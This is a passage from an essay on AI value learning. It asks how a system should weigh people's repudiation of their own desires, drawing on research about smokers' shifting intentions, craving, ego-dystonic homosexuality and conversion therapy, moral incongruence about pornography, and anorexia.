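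That reading is implausible for ordinary remarks about phones. It also fails if the woman changes her mind. If she disowns the videos on Monday and asks for more on Tuesday, the two statements together may rule out every possible reward function, whereas a learner with a moderate ratio would just become less sure. On the question of reliability, the evidence view amounts to keeping the ratio moderate and letting it vary with the circumstances.

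Many defenders of the decisive view hold that a genuine repudiation removes the desire's claim, which is not a statement about how often people are right. When someone with the power to resign writes "I resign", her letter ends her employment rather than making it more probable that she has left. On the authority reading, a genuine repudiation similarly changes what others have reason to do for the person who makes it, and even an infinite likelihood ratio can't represent that change.

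The reflective endorsement constraint in *Constructive Alignment* is a version of this. It treats later preferences as decisive without relying on a finding that they are more often correct. The paper acknowledges that the verdict depends on when the evaluation takes place. If the woman approved of her evenings in June and rejected them in December, moving the evaluation from one month to the other would reverse the verdict without any new evidence about what is good for her.

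A system that accepts the authority reading still needs probabilities, but it groups people by whether their repudiation is real, not by whether they fall under H1 or H2. Suppose that everyone under H1 really rejects the desire, and so does a third of the women under H2, although they would miss the videos. Where stigma is strong, the learner gives H1 a probability of 0.57, and a designer who holds an evidence view that counts the lost enjoyment will leave the videos alone. A designer who holds the decisive view adds the third of H2 whose repudiation is real, which brings the probability of a real repudiation to 0.71. If he thinks that curbing the videos gains those women 4 as well, he will curb them, even though the two designers agree on every probability.

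## Repeated surveys of how stable repudiations are

If the woman says on five evenings that she wishes she didn't want her videos, a learner needs to determine whether the statements come from one lasting attitude or from separate moods. Researchers have studied this mostly in smokers, who often say they would rather not smoke and are easy to find and question again.

### Regret about starting to smoke

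*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong and colleagues, 2004) reports a telephone survey of more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, conducted between October and December 2002. About 90% agreed that they would not have started smoking if they could choose again, and the share was almost the same in every country. Regret was more common among older smokers, women, people who had tried to quit more often, and people who felt more addicted or thought smoking socially unacceptable. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports a lower figure, 71.5%, from a 2014 national survey of American adults. The surveys differ in too many ways to show whether regret had become less common.

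Fong and colleagues think their result casts doubt on some economists' view that people who take up smoking and continue are maximising their own welfare. The result is some evidence against that view, but people also regret reasonable gambles that they lose. A survey of current smokers also leaves out everyone who smoked for a few years, enjoyed it and stopped without much trouble.

The statement is also about a past decision. A man may wish he had never started smoking but, now that he smokes, not mind wanting tomorrow's cigarettes. He is like the woman with a headache, who would rather not need aspirin but doesn't disown her desire for it.

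Far fewer smokers plan to stop soon than regret smoking. *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea* reports that 43% of smokers in Canada, 42% in Australia and 33% in the United States intend to quit within six months. Across the countries it compares, the share ranges from 10% in Germany to 48% in Brazil. In South Korea, 66.4% intended to quit at some point, but only 35.4% within six months. These surveys come from different years, so the comparison with regret is rough. A smoker may also hate her craving but have no plan to quit because she has failed so often.

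A question closer to repudiation is "All things considered, would you like to give up smoking, or not?" According to Gallup's *Most U.S. Smokers Want to Quit, Have Tried Multiple Times* (2013), an average of 74% of American smokers said yes in 25 polls since 1977, and the percentage showed little lasting change. But the percentage can stay the same while individual smokers change their answers. Suppose 740 of 1,000 smokers want to quit. If 100 of them lose the wish and 100 of the others acquire it, the next poll will again count 740, although a fifth of the smokers have changed their answers.

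### Asking the same smokers again

Hughes, Keely and colleagues (2005), in *Intentions to quit smoking change over short periods of time*, followed 115 American and Swedish smokers for a month without offering them help to quit. They randomly assigned some to answer questions about quitting at the start and after 7, 14 and 30 days, and others only at the start and after 30 days. Depending on the measure, 12–17% had changed their answers after a week and 17–34% after a month.

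Some people would have changed their answer even without a week's wait. Mainy, Dibenedetto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Immediate test-retest reliabilities of intention to quit smoking measures* by asking 722 American smokers the same questions twice within a few minutes, with 13 unrelated questions on subjects such as travel in between. Most of the team worked for the tobacco company Philip Morris International. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if everyone repeats their answer and 0 if the answers agree no more often than chance. When people were asked whether they were seriously considering quitting within six months, kappa was 0.95, which works out at about 2% of people changing their answer.

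Mainy and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Donovan and colleagues, which asked people the same question twice, again with almost no time in between. The question placed people in one of four stages of quitting, and only about 80% gave the same answer both times.

| | Time between answers | Share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainy and colleagues, six-month question | Minutes | About 2% |
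| Donovan and colleagues, four stages | Almost none | About 20% |
| Hughes and colleagues | 7 days | 12–17% |
| Hughes and colleagues | 14 days | 15–25% |
| Hughes and colleagues | 30 days | 17–34% |

Most of the change over a week is real if the true error rate is near 2%, but error could account for all of it if the rate is near 20%. The 2% is probably too low, because people can remember their answers from a few minutes earlier, and the 20% may be too high, because four categories give people more chances to pick the wrong one. But error alone should produce about as many changes after a week as after a month. The rise between 7 and 30 days therefore suggests that some smokers did change their minds, though with 115 people and overlapping ranges the evidence is modest.

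The choice of question made more difference than the passage of time. Mainy and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two questionnaires. One asked whether they were seriously considering quitting within six months, and 66% of those who received it counted as intending to quit. The other asked people to pick the statement that best described them, from a list ranging from no belief that they should stop, through thinking they should and wanting to, to a strong desire and a plan to stop soon. In that group, 30% or 43% counted as intending to quit, depending on which statements the researchers included.

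The list separates "I think I should stop" from "I want to stop", a distinction that also mattered in the case of Huckleberry Finn. According to Mainy and colleagues, earlier research found that wanting or intending to stop predicts an attempt to quit, but only believing that one should stop does not. A learner that recorded "I should watch less" and "I want to watch less" as the same repudiation would lose this distinction.

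Smokers themselves describe more change than these figures suggest. Herzog and Pokhrel asked 1,567 smokers in Hawaii whether their motivation to quit changed from day to day, and 64.7% said it did. The figure for American smokers generally may be lower. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Automated Smoking Treatment for People With HIV*, the plan for a clinical trial, cites an estimate of 41%. Both figures are compatible with Hughes's results, because a smoker's motivation can change daily without moving her from one broad category to another.

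Herzog and Pokhrel also found that the smokers with changeable motivation were more interested in quitting than the others. They were less dependent on cigarettes and more confident that they could stop, and they had tried more recently. This is a problem for the rule in Armstrong's toy model that subtracts the standard deviation of a person's answers from their average. A smoker with no interest in quitting can say so consistently, while one who is struggling to quit may be hopeful on Monday and despondent on Tuesday. The rule would give the struggling smoker's repudiation less weight because she is struggling.

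### Daily and hourly questions

Peters and Hughes followed 220 daily smokers for *The day-to-day process of stopping or reducing smoking* (2009). Some planned to quit, abruptly or gradually, some to cut down, and some to change nothing. Every night for 28 days, the smokers called a voice-mail system to report how much they had smoked and what they intended to do the next day. Most moved back and forth several times between smoking, cutting down and abstaining, and most of those who had planned to quit abruptly only cut down.

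The smokers' nightly intentions to quit the next day still strongly predicted abstinence, although their intentions to cut down only weakly predicted cutting down. A learner that collected their plans only once, at the start of the month, would have missed most of this information.

More recent studies question people several times a day on their phones, a method called ecological momentary assessment or experience sampling. In *Within-Day Dynamics of Self-Efficacy and Smoking Attitudes*, 348 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day reported how they felt about smoking and how confident they were that they could cut down. On days when their confidence grew and their view of smoking worsened, they were most likely to have skipped a cigarette and were most motivated to quit by the end of the day.

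*A Pilot Randomised Trial Investigating the Effects of Including Efficacy Messaging*, which tested warning labels, found a similar pattern over 14 days. People who were generally confident that they could quit did not have stronger intentions to quit than other people. But when a person's confidence was one point above her own average, her intention to quit was 0.40 points higher that day. When her rating of the danger of smoking rose by one point, her intention to quit was 0.42 points higher.

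These correlations don't show what causes what, since a smoker who has decided to quit may talk herself into confidence. But if confidence does affect what people say they want, a learner could easily misread a repudiation that fades. Suppose the woman says in March that she wants to be rid of her taste for the videos, and by May she has stopped saying it. She may have come to like her evenings, or she may have tried to stop four times and given up hope. Asking whether she would get rid of the taste if doing so were easy would help the learner tell which is true.

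Intentions also fail to predict behaviour in some studies. In *Stable and momentary psychosocial correlates of everyday smoking*, only 25% of smokers reported no intention to quit at every prompt, but neither smokers' average intention nor changes in it significantly predicted whether they were smoking at the time. The researchers suggest that smoking is too habitual for intentions to influence it much, particularly as people were under a smoking ban or someone else's restrictions at only about 11% of prompts. Peters and Hughes may have found a different result because they recruited many people who were already planning a change and asked them about the following day.

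The intentions people failed to carry out may still have been sincere. Frankfurt's unwilling addict also intends to abstain but takes the drug. A test that accepted only the repudiations people act on would exclude him.

### What people want when they are craving

Calm people tend to underestimate how strongly a craving will affect them. While they are craving something, they find it hard to appreciate how little they will care about it later. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap, where "hot" means strongly affected by a feeling such as hunger, pain or craving.

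Treatment for opioid addiction lets researchers compare the same person when craving is weak and when it is strong, because craving returns as a dose wears off. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, patients on methadone bid for items, some of them related to drugs. They craved opioids more 24 hours after a dose than shortly after one. Overall, the more they associated an item with drugs, the less they bid for it, as one might expect of people who had sought treatment. This reluctance weakened when a patient's craving was stronger than usual.

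*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes an earlier experiment by Giordano and colleagues on how much people care about later rewards. Thirteen patients made choices two hours after taking buprenorphine, another treatment for opioid dependence, and again five days after a dose, when it had worn off. They did this four times in each condition over eight weeks. In withdrawal, they discounted future money and future heroin more steeply, whatever the amount. If a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, steeper discounting means a higher *k*. As an invented example, $100 in 30 days is worth about $77 today if *k* is 0.01, and $40 if *k* is 0.05.

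Another 13 people began the experiment but did not finish it, because they did not return or did not provide drug-free urine samples. The result therefore describes patients who stayed off other opioids for two months. According to the review's title, experiments on other kinds of deprivation have had inconsistent results, so a designer shouldn't assume that a tired or hungry user always becomes more impatient.

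Patients were not asked in either experiment whether they wished to be free of the craving. A patient might offer more for a drug at the end of the day and still reject her desire for it as firmly as she did in the morning. The experiments do show that the strength of the desire she is rejecting depends on when a researcher asks.

Both kinds of report are therefore incomplete. At eight in the morning, the woman knows how tired she is, but she may have forgotten how long the previous evening seemed before she picked up her phone. At ten at night, she knows how much she wants to be distracted, and tomorrow's tiredness hardly matters to her. A person who isn't in pain is not obviously the best judge of what relief from pain is worth, so the calm report isn't necessarily her real view.

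Averaging her calm and craving ratings isn't neutral, because the designer who schedules the prompts also chooses how much each state counts. Suppose she is awake for 16 hours and craves the videos during two of them, and that she rates her repudiation at 5 when calm and 1 when craving. Prompts spread evenly over the day would give an average of (14 × 5 + 2 × 1)/16, or 4.5. If the feed asked her only when she opened the app to watch, the average would be 1.

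### Desires that conflict with a goal

Several research groups have studied ordinary desires using a procedure based on work by Hofmann and colleagues. In *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life*, participants carried a phone that sounded an alarm eight times a day for a week. At each alarm, they reported whether they had felt a desire, whether it conflicted with a long-term goal or personal standard, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

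The researchers count acting on a conflicted desire as a self-control failure, but they calculate its frequency differently. *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life* divides the number of failures by all the questionnaires a person answered. *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship* divides it by the questionnaires in which she reported a conflict. Suppose someone answers 50 questionnaires, reports a conflict in 10 and gives in 6 times. Her failure rate is 12% by the first calculation and 60% by the second. A value learner should use the 60% to estimate how often she gives in when she is conflicted, and the 10 conflicts in 50 questionnaires, or 20%, to estimate how often she is conflicted.

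A feed has neither figure. It records the six evenings when she gave in but not the four when she left the phone in another room. Those four will be missing from her record unless someone asks her about them.

Reported conflict is still only a rough sign of repudiation. A man who wants cake a week before his wedding may report a conflict because he also wants to fit into his suit, even though he has no objection to liking cake. And a smoker who despises her craving but gave up resisting it years ago may no longer report a conflict when she lights a cigarette.

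*No evidence for a reciprocal relationship* is unusual in repeating the procedure with the same people after three and six years. It found no evidence that self-control failures in daily life and addictive behaviour drive each other over time. Participation in the phone surveys fell from 331 people to 240 and then to 170, so the study could have missed an effect among those who left. Even so, its results don't support a designer treating a week of broken resolutions as an early sign of addiction.

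### Three reasons why an answer changes

A person's answers may differ between surveys because of measurement error, because she has changed her mind, or because she has been ambivalent all along. Suppose three women rate how strongly they repudiate their desire for videos eight times over several months, and each averages 3. Ann's ratings vary between 2 and 4 with no pattern. Beth gave four ratings of 5, changed jobs, and then gave four ratings of 1. Cora answers 5 when surveyed in the morning and 1 when surveyed at night.

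Ann's feed should use the average. Her attitude seems to be steady, and the scatter comes from having to turn it into a number. How many ratings the feed needs depends on how much they scatter. Researchers often measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in a set of answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If *r* is the intraclass correlation for one rating, the reliability of an average of *n* ratings is

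*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula assumes that the deviations are independent, and it fits some real data well. *A mixed-methods investigation of an ecological momentary assessment protocol for cigarette-smoking youth* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.33 for momentary craving, so a single rating is a poor guide to how much a young smoker usually craves cigarettes. Participants answered 27 prompts on average, or about 13 each on odd and even days. For 13 ratings, the formula gives 0.86, the same as the correlation the researchers found between people's averages on odd and even days. Five ratings would give 0.71, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. More ratings can't remove an error that all of them share, such as one caused by shame.

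For Beth, the average of 3 is wrong for every day the feed might have used it. The feed should use her recent answers and discard the old ones. It also needs to ask again from time to time, or it would still be acting on her earlier ratings of 5. The results of Hughes and colleagues suggest that a monthly question would catch a fair number of changes. But in their experiment, the smokers who answered four times moved further towards quitting than those who answered twice, although nobody had tried to persuade either group. Asking Beth about her videos every day might therefore change her attitude as well as annoy her.

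Cora hasn't changed her mind since the first day. She objects to the videos in the morning and wants them at night, and she will probably do the same next week. Tobacco in Australia's *What we know about smokers who are persuaded* describes a similar struggle in smokers, whose motivation fluctuates as their negative thoughts about smoking compete with their dependence and their surroundings. An average of 3 would describe Cora as someone who mildly objects all day, which she never does. If the feed used her latest answer, as it should with Beth, it would reverse itself twice a day.

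Her feed should ask at both times, keep the two sets of answers separate, and stop asking once the pattern is clear. It could then tell her about the pattern and ask what she wants done about it. The data on smokers in Hawaii suggest that many people recognise this kind of fluctuation in themselves. But she will be in one of her two moods when she replies, and more ratings won't settle which mood should decide.

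Surveys need some planning to tell the three women apart. Asking the same question twice within minutes gives a rough estimate of error. If answers differ more after a month than after a day, people are probably changing their minds. A feed can detect a pattern like Cora's only if it records the time and circumstances of each answer, which a running average would not keep.

### Whether second-order attitudes are steadier

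Ashton and Franklin claimed that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. The phone studies appear to support this. The intraclass correlation for the intention to quit was 0.84 in *Stable and momentary psychosocial correlates of everyday smoking*, compared with 0.33 for craving among the young smokers and 0.56 among the methadone patients. That paper cites the 0.84 as a sign that people's intentions varied considerably, but on the usual definition it means only 16% of the variation came from changes within a person.

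The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an intraclass correlation also depends on how much people differ from each other. Suppose that each person's craving and intention to quit are equally changeable, both varying over time with a variance of 1. If people's usual levels of craving have a variance of 0.5, the correlation for craving is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If their usual intentions have a variance of 5.25, because some people are desperate to quit and others never think about it, the correlation for intentions is 5.25/6.25, or 0.84.

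An intention to quit isn't a second-order desire either. It is a plan, and someone can form it just because her doctor insisted or cigarettes became too expensive, without minding that she likes to smoke. Craving is also a particularly unsteady first-order desire to use for the comparison. When the researchers averaged young smokers' cravings over a couple of weeks of prompts, the averages were very consistent, so the general liking for cigarettes behind those cravings may be as stable as any wish to be rid of it.

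A fair test would repeatedly ask the same people, at the same moments and on the same scale, how much they want to watch and how much they wish they didn't want to. It would then compare how much each answer varies over time for each person, rather than how much people differ from one another. If the woman's desire swung between 2 and 9 over a month while her repudiation stayed between 5 and 6, Ashton and Franklin would be right about her.

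Her feed could then rely on one or two careful answers about the repudiation, but would need many more to estimate how strong the desire usually is. The answers would still not show whether she was right to reject the desire. Emily, the chemistry student, for example, kept condemning her wish to leave her programme until the day she left.

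## Cases in which stigma produced the repudiation

A person may steadily reject a desire for years because the people around her have long condemned it. American psychiatrists once based a diagnosis on this kind of rejection. From 1980 to 1987, their diagnostic manual listed "ego-dystonic homosexuality" as a disorder of people who were attracted to their own sex and did not want to be. A desire is ego-dystonic if the person who has it feels it conflicts with who she is.

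### A diagnosis that depended on the patient's own view

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in 1952 and as a "sexual deviation" in 1968. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) explains that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions mostly from patients who sought treatment. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists mostly ignored such research until gay activists disrupted the Association's meetings in 1970 and 1971.

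Robert Spitzer chaired the American Psychiatric Association subcommittee that reviewed whether homosexuality was a mental disorder. He concluded that nearly all mental disorders regularly cause distress or impair a person's functioning, and that homosexuality does neither. The Association's trustees voted in December 1973 to remove homosexuality from the diagnostic manual. Opponents demanded a referendum, in which 58% of the 10,000 members who voted supported the trustees.

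The DSM kept a diagnosis, at first called sexual orientation disturbance, for people who found their same-sex attractions distressing and wanted to change them. *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (Spitzer, 1981) describes it as a compromise between those who thought homosexuality was always a disorder and those who thought it was a normal variation. In 1980 the third edition replaced it with ego-dystonic homosexuality.

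To qualify for the new diagnosis, a patient had to state explicitly that his homosexual arousal was unwanted and a persistent source of distress. The American Psychiatric Association (1980) told clinicians not to use it if the wish to change might be a brief reaction to discovering the attraction. The criteria therefore excluded passing moods, which repeated surveys are also good at detecting. A patient whose distress came from stigma still qualified, even though the entry attributed the disorder to society's negative attitudes towards homosexuality, which patients had internalised.

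Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* quotes Spitzer acknowledging in 1981 that many people blamed the distress on discrimination and on society's expectation of heterosexuality. Critics asked whether people of colour unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were mentally ill. In theory, the earlier diagnosis also covered heterosexuals who wanted to become gay, but Drescher thinks such a patient unlikely. Freud had remarked much earlier that, "for good practical reasons", nobody attempts that conversion. If nearly everyone who wants to change a trait wants to change it in the direction society rewards, those rewards probably explain part of the desire.

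The Association dropped the diagnosis in 1987 because it had come from a political compromise and did not meet the manual's own definition of a disorder. The World Health Organization adopted a similar category in 1990. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* (Cochran, Drescher and colleagues, 2014) recommended removing it from the next edition of the WHO's classification, which no longer contains it.

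### How clinicians answered requests to change

Clinicians who offered to change a patient's orientation could appeal to self-determination, arguing that the patient was an adult who had said what he wanted and that a therapist who refused him was imposing her own values. Their opponents replied that a therapist who offers a cure reinforces the idea that the patient's orientation needs one.

The American Psychological Association's *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), the report of a task force on which Drescher served, traces part of this dispute to two ideas of living consistently. Telic congruence means living by one's values, while organismic congruence means living with a sense of wholeness in what one feels. The psychologist Throckmorton writes that many religious clients experience their attraction as who they are, but not as how they ought to live. The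 two ideas favor opposite choices for such a client, much as Frankfurt's and Arpaly's views do.

The task force also reviewed 55 studies, published between 1960 and 2007, to see whether the treatments worked. The few that resembled proper experiments dated from 1969 to 1978, and only one compared people who received treatment with people who did not. Lasting change was uncommon. Participants were still attracted to their own sex, though some responded less strongly to sexual images in the laboratory. After aversive treatments, which paired such images with electric shocks or nausea, some participants lost sexual feeling altogether or became anxious, depressed or suicidal.

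The task force concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to succeed and involve some risk of harm. It found no study from 1999 onwards good enough to show whether more recent methods worked or were safe. Some people said these efforts had helped them live by their faith and find others in the same position. The task force thought support groups could provide those benefits without promising a change of orientation.

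Research since then mostly agrees, but much of it has the same weaknesses. For *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation*, Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026) formed a team that deliberately included conservatives and liberals, religious and nonreligious researchers. They summarize the literature as showing that many participants, and probably most, find change efforts bad for their health, and that few change their orientation. A few studies found no average harm or even some benefit, typically among religious conservatives. But most studies ask people to look back, and people who have given up trying to change may remember the attempt as worse than it was, while those still trying may see it as better.

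The size of the harm is also disputed. Meyer and Blosnich (2022) cite an analysis of a nationally representative sample in which people who had been through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having considered suicide, and 88% higher odds of an attempt causing minor injury. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, objected that some of this distress may have come before the change efforts, which is a reasonable worry because desperate people may be more likely to seek a cure. He reanalysed data on 1,518 people and reported no later behavioural harm. Meyer and Blosnich, whose paper has the same title, replied that his way of correcting for timing was flawed.

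Those who still defend the therapy rely heavily on patients' own reports. *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation* cites a later study by Spitzer, who interviewed people who said they had changed. Among the men, 43% recalled being markedly or extremely depressed beforehand, and 1% said they were afterwards. Spitzer interviewed only people who claimed success, so his figures leave out those who tried and failed. In 2012 he withdrew his conclusions because he had no way to judge whether the accounts of change were true.

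According to Lefevor and colleagues, 27 American states have banned therapists from trying to change minors' sexual orientation. In March 2026 the Supreme Court sided with a Colorado counsellor who wanted to talk with young clients about reducing "unwanted sexual attractions". CBS News' *Supreme Court rules against Colorado's conversion therapy ban on First Amendment grounds* explains that the 8–1 ruling was narrow. The justices found that Colorado's ban restricted her speech based on viewpoint, and told the lower courts to review it more strictly. They did not decide whether such therapy works or how much weight a client's wish should have.

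### What a value learner would have done with the request

A hypothetical value learner in 1980 recommends books, clubs and people to meet. Every month for two years, a man tells it that he wishes he were not attracted to men. He is sincere and calm, and he has thought about little else.

A learner following the decisive view would stop serving his attraction. It would remove novels with gay characters and stop introducing him to gay men. It would probably also remove Hooker's study and any memoir by a man who was content to be gay, because the user's interest in them might come from the desire he had disowned. This would take away the material most likely to make him reconsider, and the learner would then count his next repudiation as further confirmation.

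Defenders of the decisive view can answer that a man who rejects his attraction to men because he thinks it is an illness is not fully informed, so his repudiation doesn't qualify. But the learner's own sources may contain the same mistake. A learner built in 1965 from the psychiatric literature would have treated a contented gay man as misinformed and told him that he was ill.

Learning from a user's behaviour instead of his stated desires would not solve the problem. A gay man who fears losing his job may avoid gay bars, marry a woman and have children. His choices and his words would agree, and a learner might treat them as two independent signs that he wanted a heterosexual life, although the same fear produced both.

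Even if the man's repudiation had full authority over what should happen to his attraction, nobody could reliably remove it, according to the evidence on change efforts. He would lose the company he still desired. The American Psychological Association's task force recommended that, instead of trying to change the attraction, therapists help a client examine his beliefs and cope with stigma, and let him decide how to identify himself and how to live. If he chose celibacy, the therapist would respect that. In Frankfurt's terms, the therapist lets the client form his own second-order volition about whether to act on the attraction, and declines only to try to change his desires.

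### Feeling addicted to pornography

Disapproval can also affect what people believe about their self-control. A man who thinks pornography is sinful and watches it twice a month may conclude that he is addicted, because he keeps doing what he has resolved not to do. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues call this conflict moral incongruence. *The Social Representations of Pornography Consumers Among Individuals in Romantic Relationships* defines it as the gap between a person's moral disapproval of pornography and their use of it.

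In 2015 Grubbs's group reported results from two samples of students (331 and 97) and one of 208 adults recruited online. In all three samples, more religious people were more likely to feel addicted to pornography, even after controlling for how much they used. In the student samples, moral disapproval accounted for the link. Religious people who used pornography did not use more of it than other users.

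The amount of use matters too. Grubbs and two other colleagues later surveyed 2,075 Americans. *The Pornography "Rebooting" Experience* cites their finding that 47% of men and 16% of women used pornography at least monthly. Only about 11% of men and 3% of women agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted. Both heavier use and greater moral incongruence made people more likely to agree.

*From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* describes two pathways in Grubbs's model. Some people are distressed because they can't control their pornography use, and others because they disapprove of it. A person can be in both positions, and there are several reasons not to attribute every complaint to disapproval.

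A person's disapproval of his own pornography use can raise his score for perceived addiction even if his control is perfect. According to *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, perceived addiction has three components, one of which is emotional distress about using pornography. A person who disapproves of his own use will naturally feel distressed by it, so he will score higher on a scale that includes distress. Researchers can avoid this by asking only whether he agrees that he is addicted.

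How much pornography someone watches is also a poor measure of their control over it. Someone who watches once a month may be unable to stop for the rest of that night. Some people also have complaints that aren't moral. Respondents in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* said that pornography worsened their anxiety or loneliness, or that they had drifted towards material they once found disgusting. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* reports estimates from 42 countries that 3.2% to 16.6% of people have problematic use, meaning they cannot control it and it harms their lives.

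The World Health Organization now recognises compulsive sexual behaviour as a disorder, but excludes distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval. The 1980 psychiatric diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality had no such exclusion, and few patients would have qualified for it if it had.

Grubbs's findings give a value learner more reason to doubt a man's claim "I am addicted" than his claim "I wish I didn't want this". The first is about control, so the learner can check it against how often he tries to stop and fails. His disapproval may be what makes the second accurate. If the learner shows him that he can stop whenever he likes, he may be relieved and still want to be rid of the desire.

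### Private and face-to-face answers

People may also report a disapproval they don't feel. Social desirability bias is the tendency to overreport what others approve of and underreport what they condemn. In *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) conclude from a review of experiments that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, but also on whether a person has anything embarrassing to hide.

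Researchers measure the bias by randomly assigning people to different ways of answering the same question. In *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996), Tourangeau and Smith did this with more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. An interviewer questioned some of them, while others answered privately on a computer, with or without a recorded voice reading the questions. When people answered privately, men and women reported closer numbers of sexual partners. This suggests they were more honest, because men and women should have about the same average number of heterosexual partners. People who answered privately were also more likely to admit using illegal drugs.

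In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates about potentially embarrassing matters and compared their answers with records. Graduates who answered on the web were the most accurate, followed by those who used an automated telephone system and then those who spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

No record shows who really repudiates a desire, but randomly assigning people to answer either an interviewer or a private screen is still useful. Suppose that 70% of women tell an interviewer that they wish they didn't want to watch videos on their phones, and only 50% say so on a private screen. With large enough groups, the difference suggests that at least 20% of the women interviewed repudiated the desire because someone was listening. It doesn't show which women did so, or that the other 50% were free of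 stigma, because a woman can feel ashamed when she is alone.

### Valuing an illness

Social pressure can make people disown a harmless desire. Other influences can also lead people to embrace desires that harm them. Many people with anorexia nervosa restrict their food to the point of starvation and regard doing so as an expression of who they are. *First, do no harm* describes the thoughts and behaviour of anorexia as ego-syntonic, the opposite of ego-dystonic. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* summarises research in which patients felt that the disorder was part of their identity, or valued being thin above staying alive.

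The case is closer to repudiation than it first appears. A starving woman usually has some desire to eat, and she may reject that desire with great conviction. A meal-planning app that followed the decisive view would help her resist her hunger. Unlike the repudiation by the man in 1980, hers can kill her, but it may be just as sincere.

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and others, interviewed patients with anorexia about their attitudes to the disorder. *Problems of Control* reports that participants in Tan's studies had great difficulty eating or accepting treatment even when they wanted to. According to *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, Hope and his colleagues found that patients struggled with anorexia and were not content with it as a "life choice". The same person may therefore value the disorder and wish to be free of it, and a value learner that asked her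 only once might record either attitude.

Clinicians disagree about how much a patient's endorsement of the disorder should count. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of psychiatrists agreed that a refusal of treatment comes from the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. But in Takimoto's (2022) survey of 223 physicians, *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, only 23% of those in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States thought such patients lacked the capacity to make appropriate decisions. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites an assessment of 70 women with anorexia in which clinicians judged 46 to have full mental capacity.

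Some who would override refusals say that anorexia gives patients "pathological values" that ordinary tests of capacity miss, because a patient can reason clearly from them. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the objection that this argument can become circular. If a clinician decides that a woman's values are pathological because she has anorexia, nothing she says in their defence can count.

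### Tests for a stigma-shaped repudiation

A designer who suspects that stigma produced a repudiation could check whether the user still repudiates the desire in private, among different people, or after learning new information. Each check gives some evidence but can mislead.

Privacy is the easiest to arrange. In the earlier calculation, one repudiation under strong stigma gave a probability of 0.57 that the woman would be better off without her videos (H1), rather than valuing them and feeling guilty (H2). Suppose she repudiated them in front of friends and the feed now asks her in private. If women under H1 repeat the repudiation 90% of the time and women under H2 half the time, repeating it raises the probability of H1 to 0.71, and dropping it lowers the probability to 0.21. The feed would curb the videos at any probability above 0.6, so her private answer decides whether it curbs them.

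But if women under H2 have come to share their friends' disapproval, they too may repeat the repudiation in private 90% of the time, in which case her private answer leaves the probability at 0.57. Asking her in private removes the listener but not any shame she has internalized. The man in 1980 might have written the same words in a diary, just as Huckleberry Finn condemned himself when he was alone.

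A change of company can reveal some of that shame. If a man disowns his attraction to men while living among people who despise it, and stops after a year among people who don't, his first surroundings probably caused much of the repudiation. But he may have either learned something from his new friends or started conforming to them. A fair test would also check whether he still accepts the attraction when he visits home. A learner can rarely arrange any of this, and one that chose a user's friends to test her values would be exerting the kind of influence that Kanwal and Tran wanted to limit.

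New information works best when a repudiation rests on a factual belief. A man who wants to change because he thinks gay men are mentally disturbed can read about Hooker's 60 subjects. One who thinks therapy will change him can read the task force's findings, and may then give up on the therapy but still wish to change. Neither finding contradicts the belief that God forbids sex between men.

A repudiation that survives new information may still be unsound. *First, do no harm* notes that patients with anorexia can often recite the risks of refusing treatment but fail to see that the risks apply to them. Malnutrition may also affect how they weigh that information.

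Some clinicians therefore look to what patients think afterwards. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* lists papers on retrospective gratitude, in which a patient is later glad that others overrode her refusal. Gratitude is some evidence, particularly when she is well nourished and free to complain, but it may also reflect months of being told that treatment was necessary. Similarly, people who were still trying to change their sexual orientation tended to speak well of the effort.

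### When a conviction is dismissed as stigma

A designer who distrusts a repudiation can explain away any evidence in its favour. If the woman repeats it in private, he can say she has internalised the stigma; if she repeats it among new friends, that she has internalised it deeply; and if she still repeats it after reading the research, that she is in denial. This reasoning is circular in the same way as the argument from pathological values, and it would let him dismiss any repudiation he disliked.

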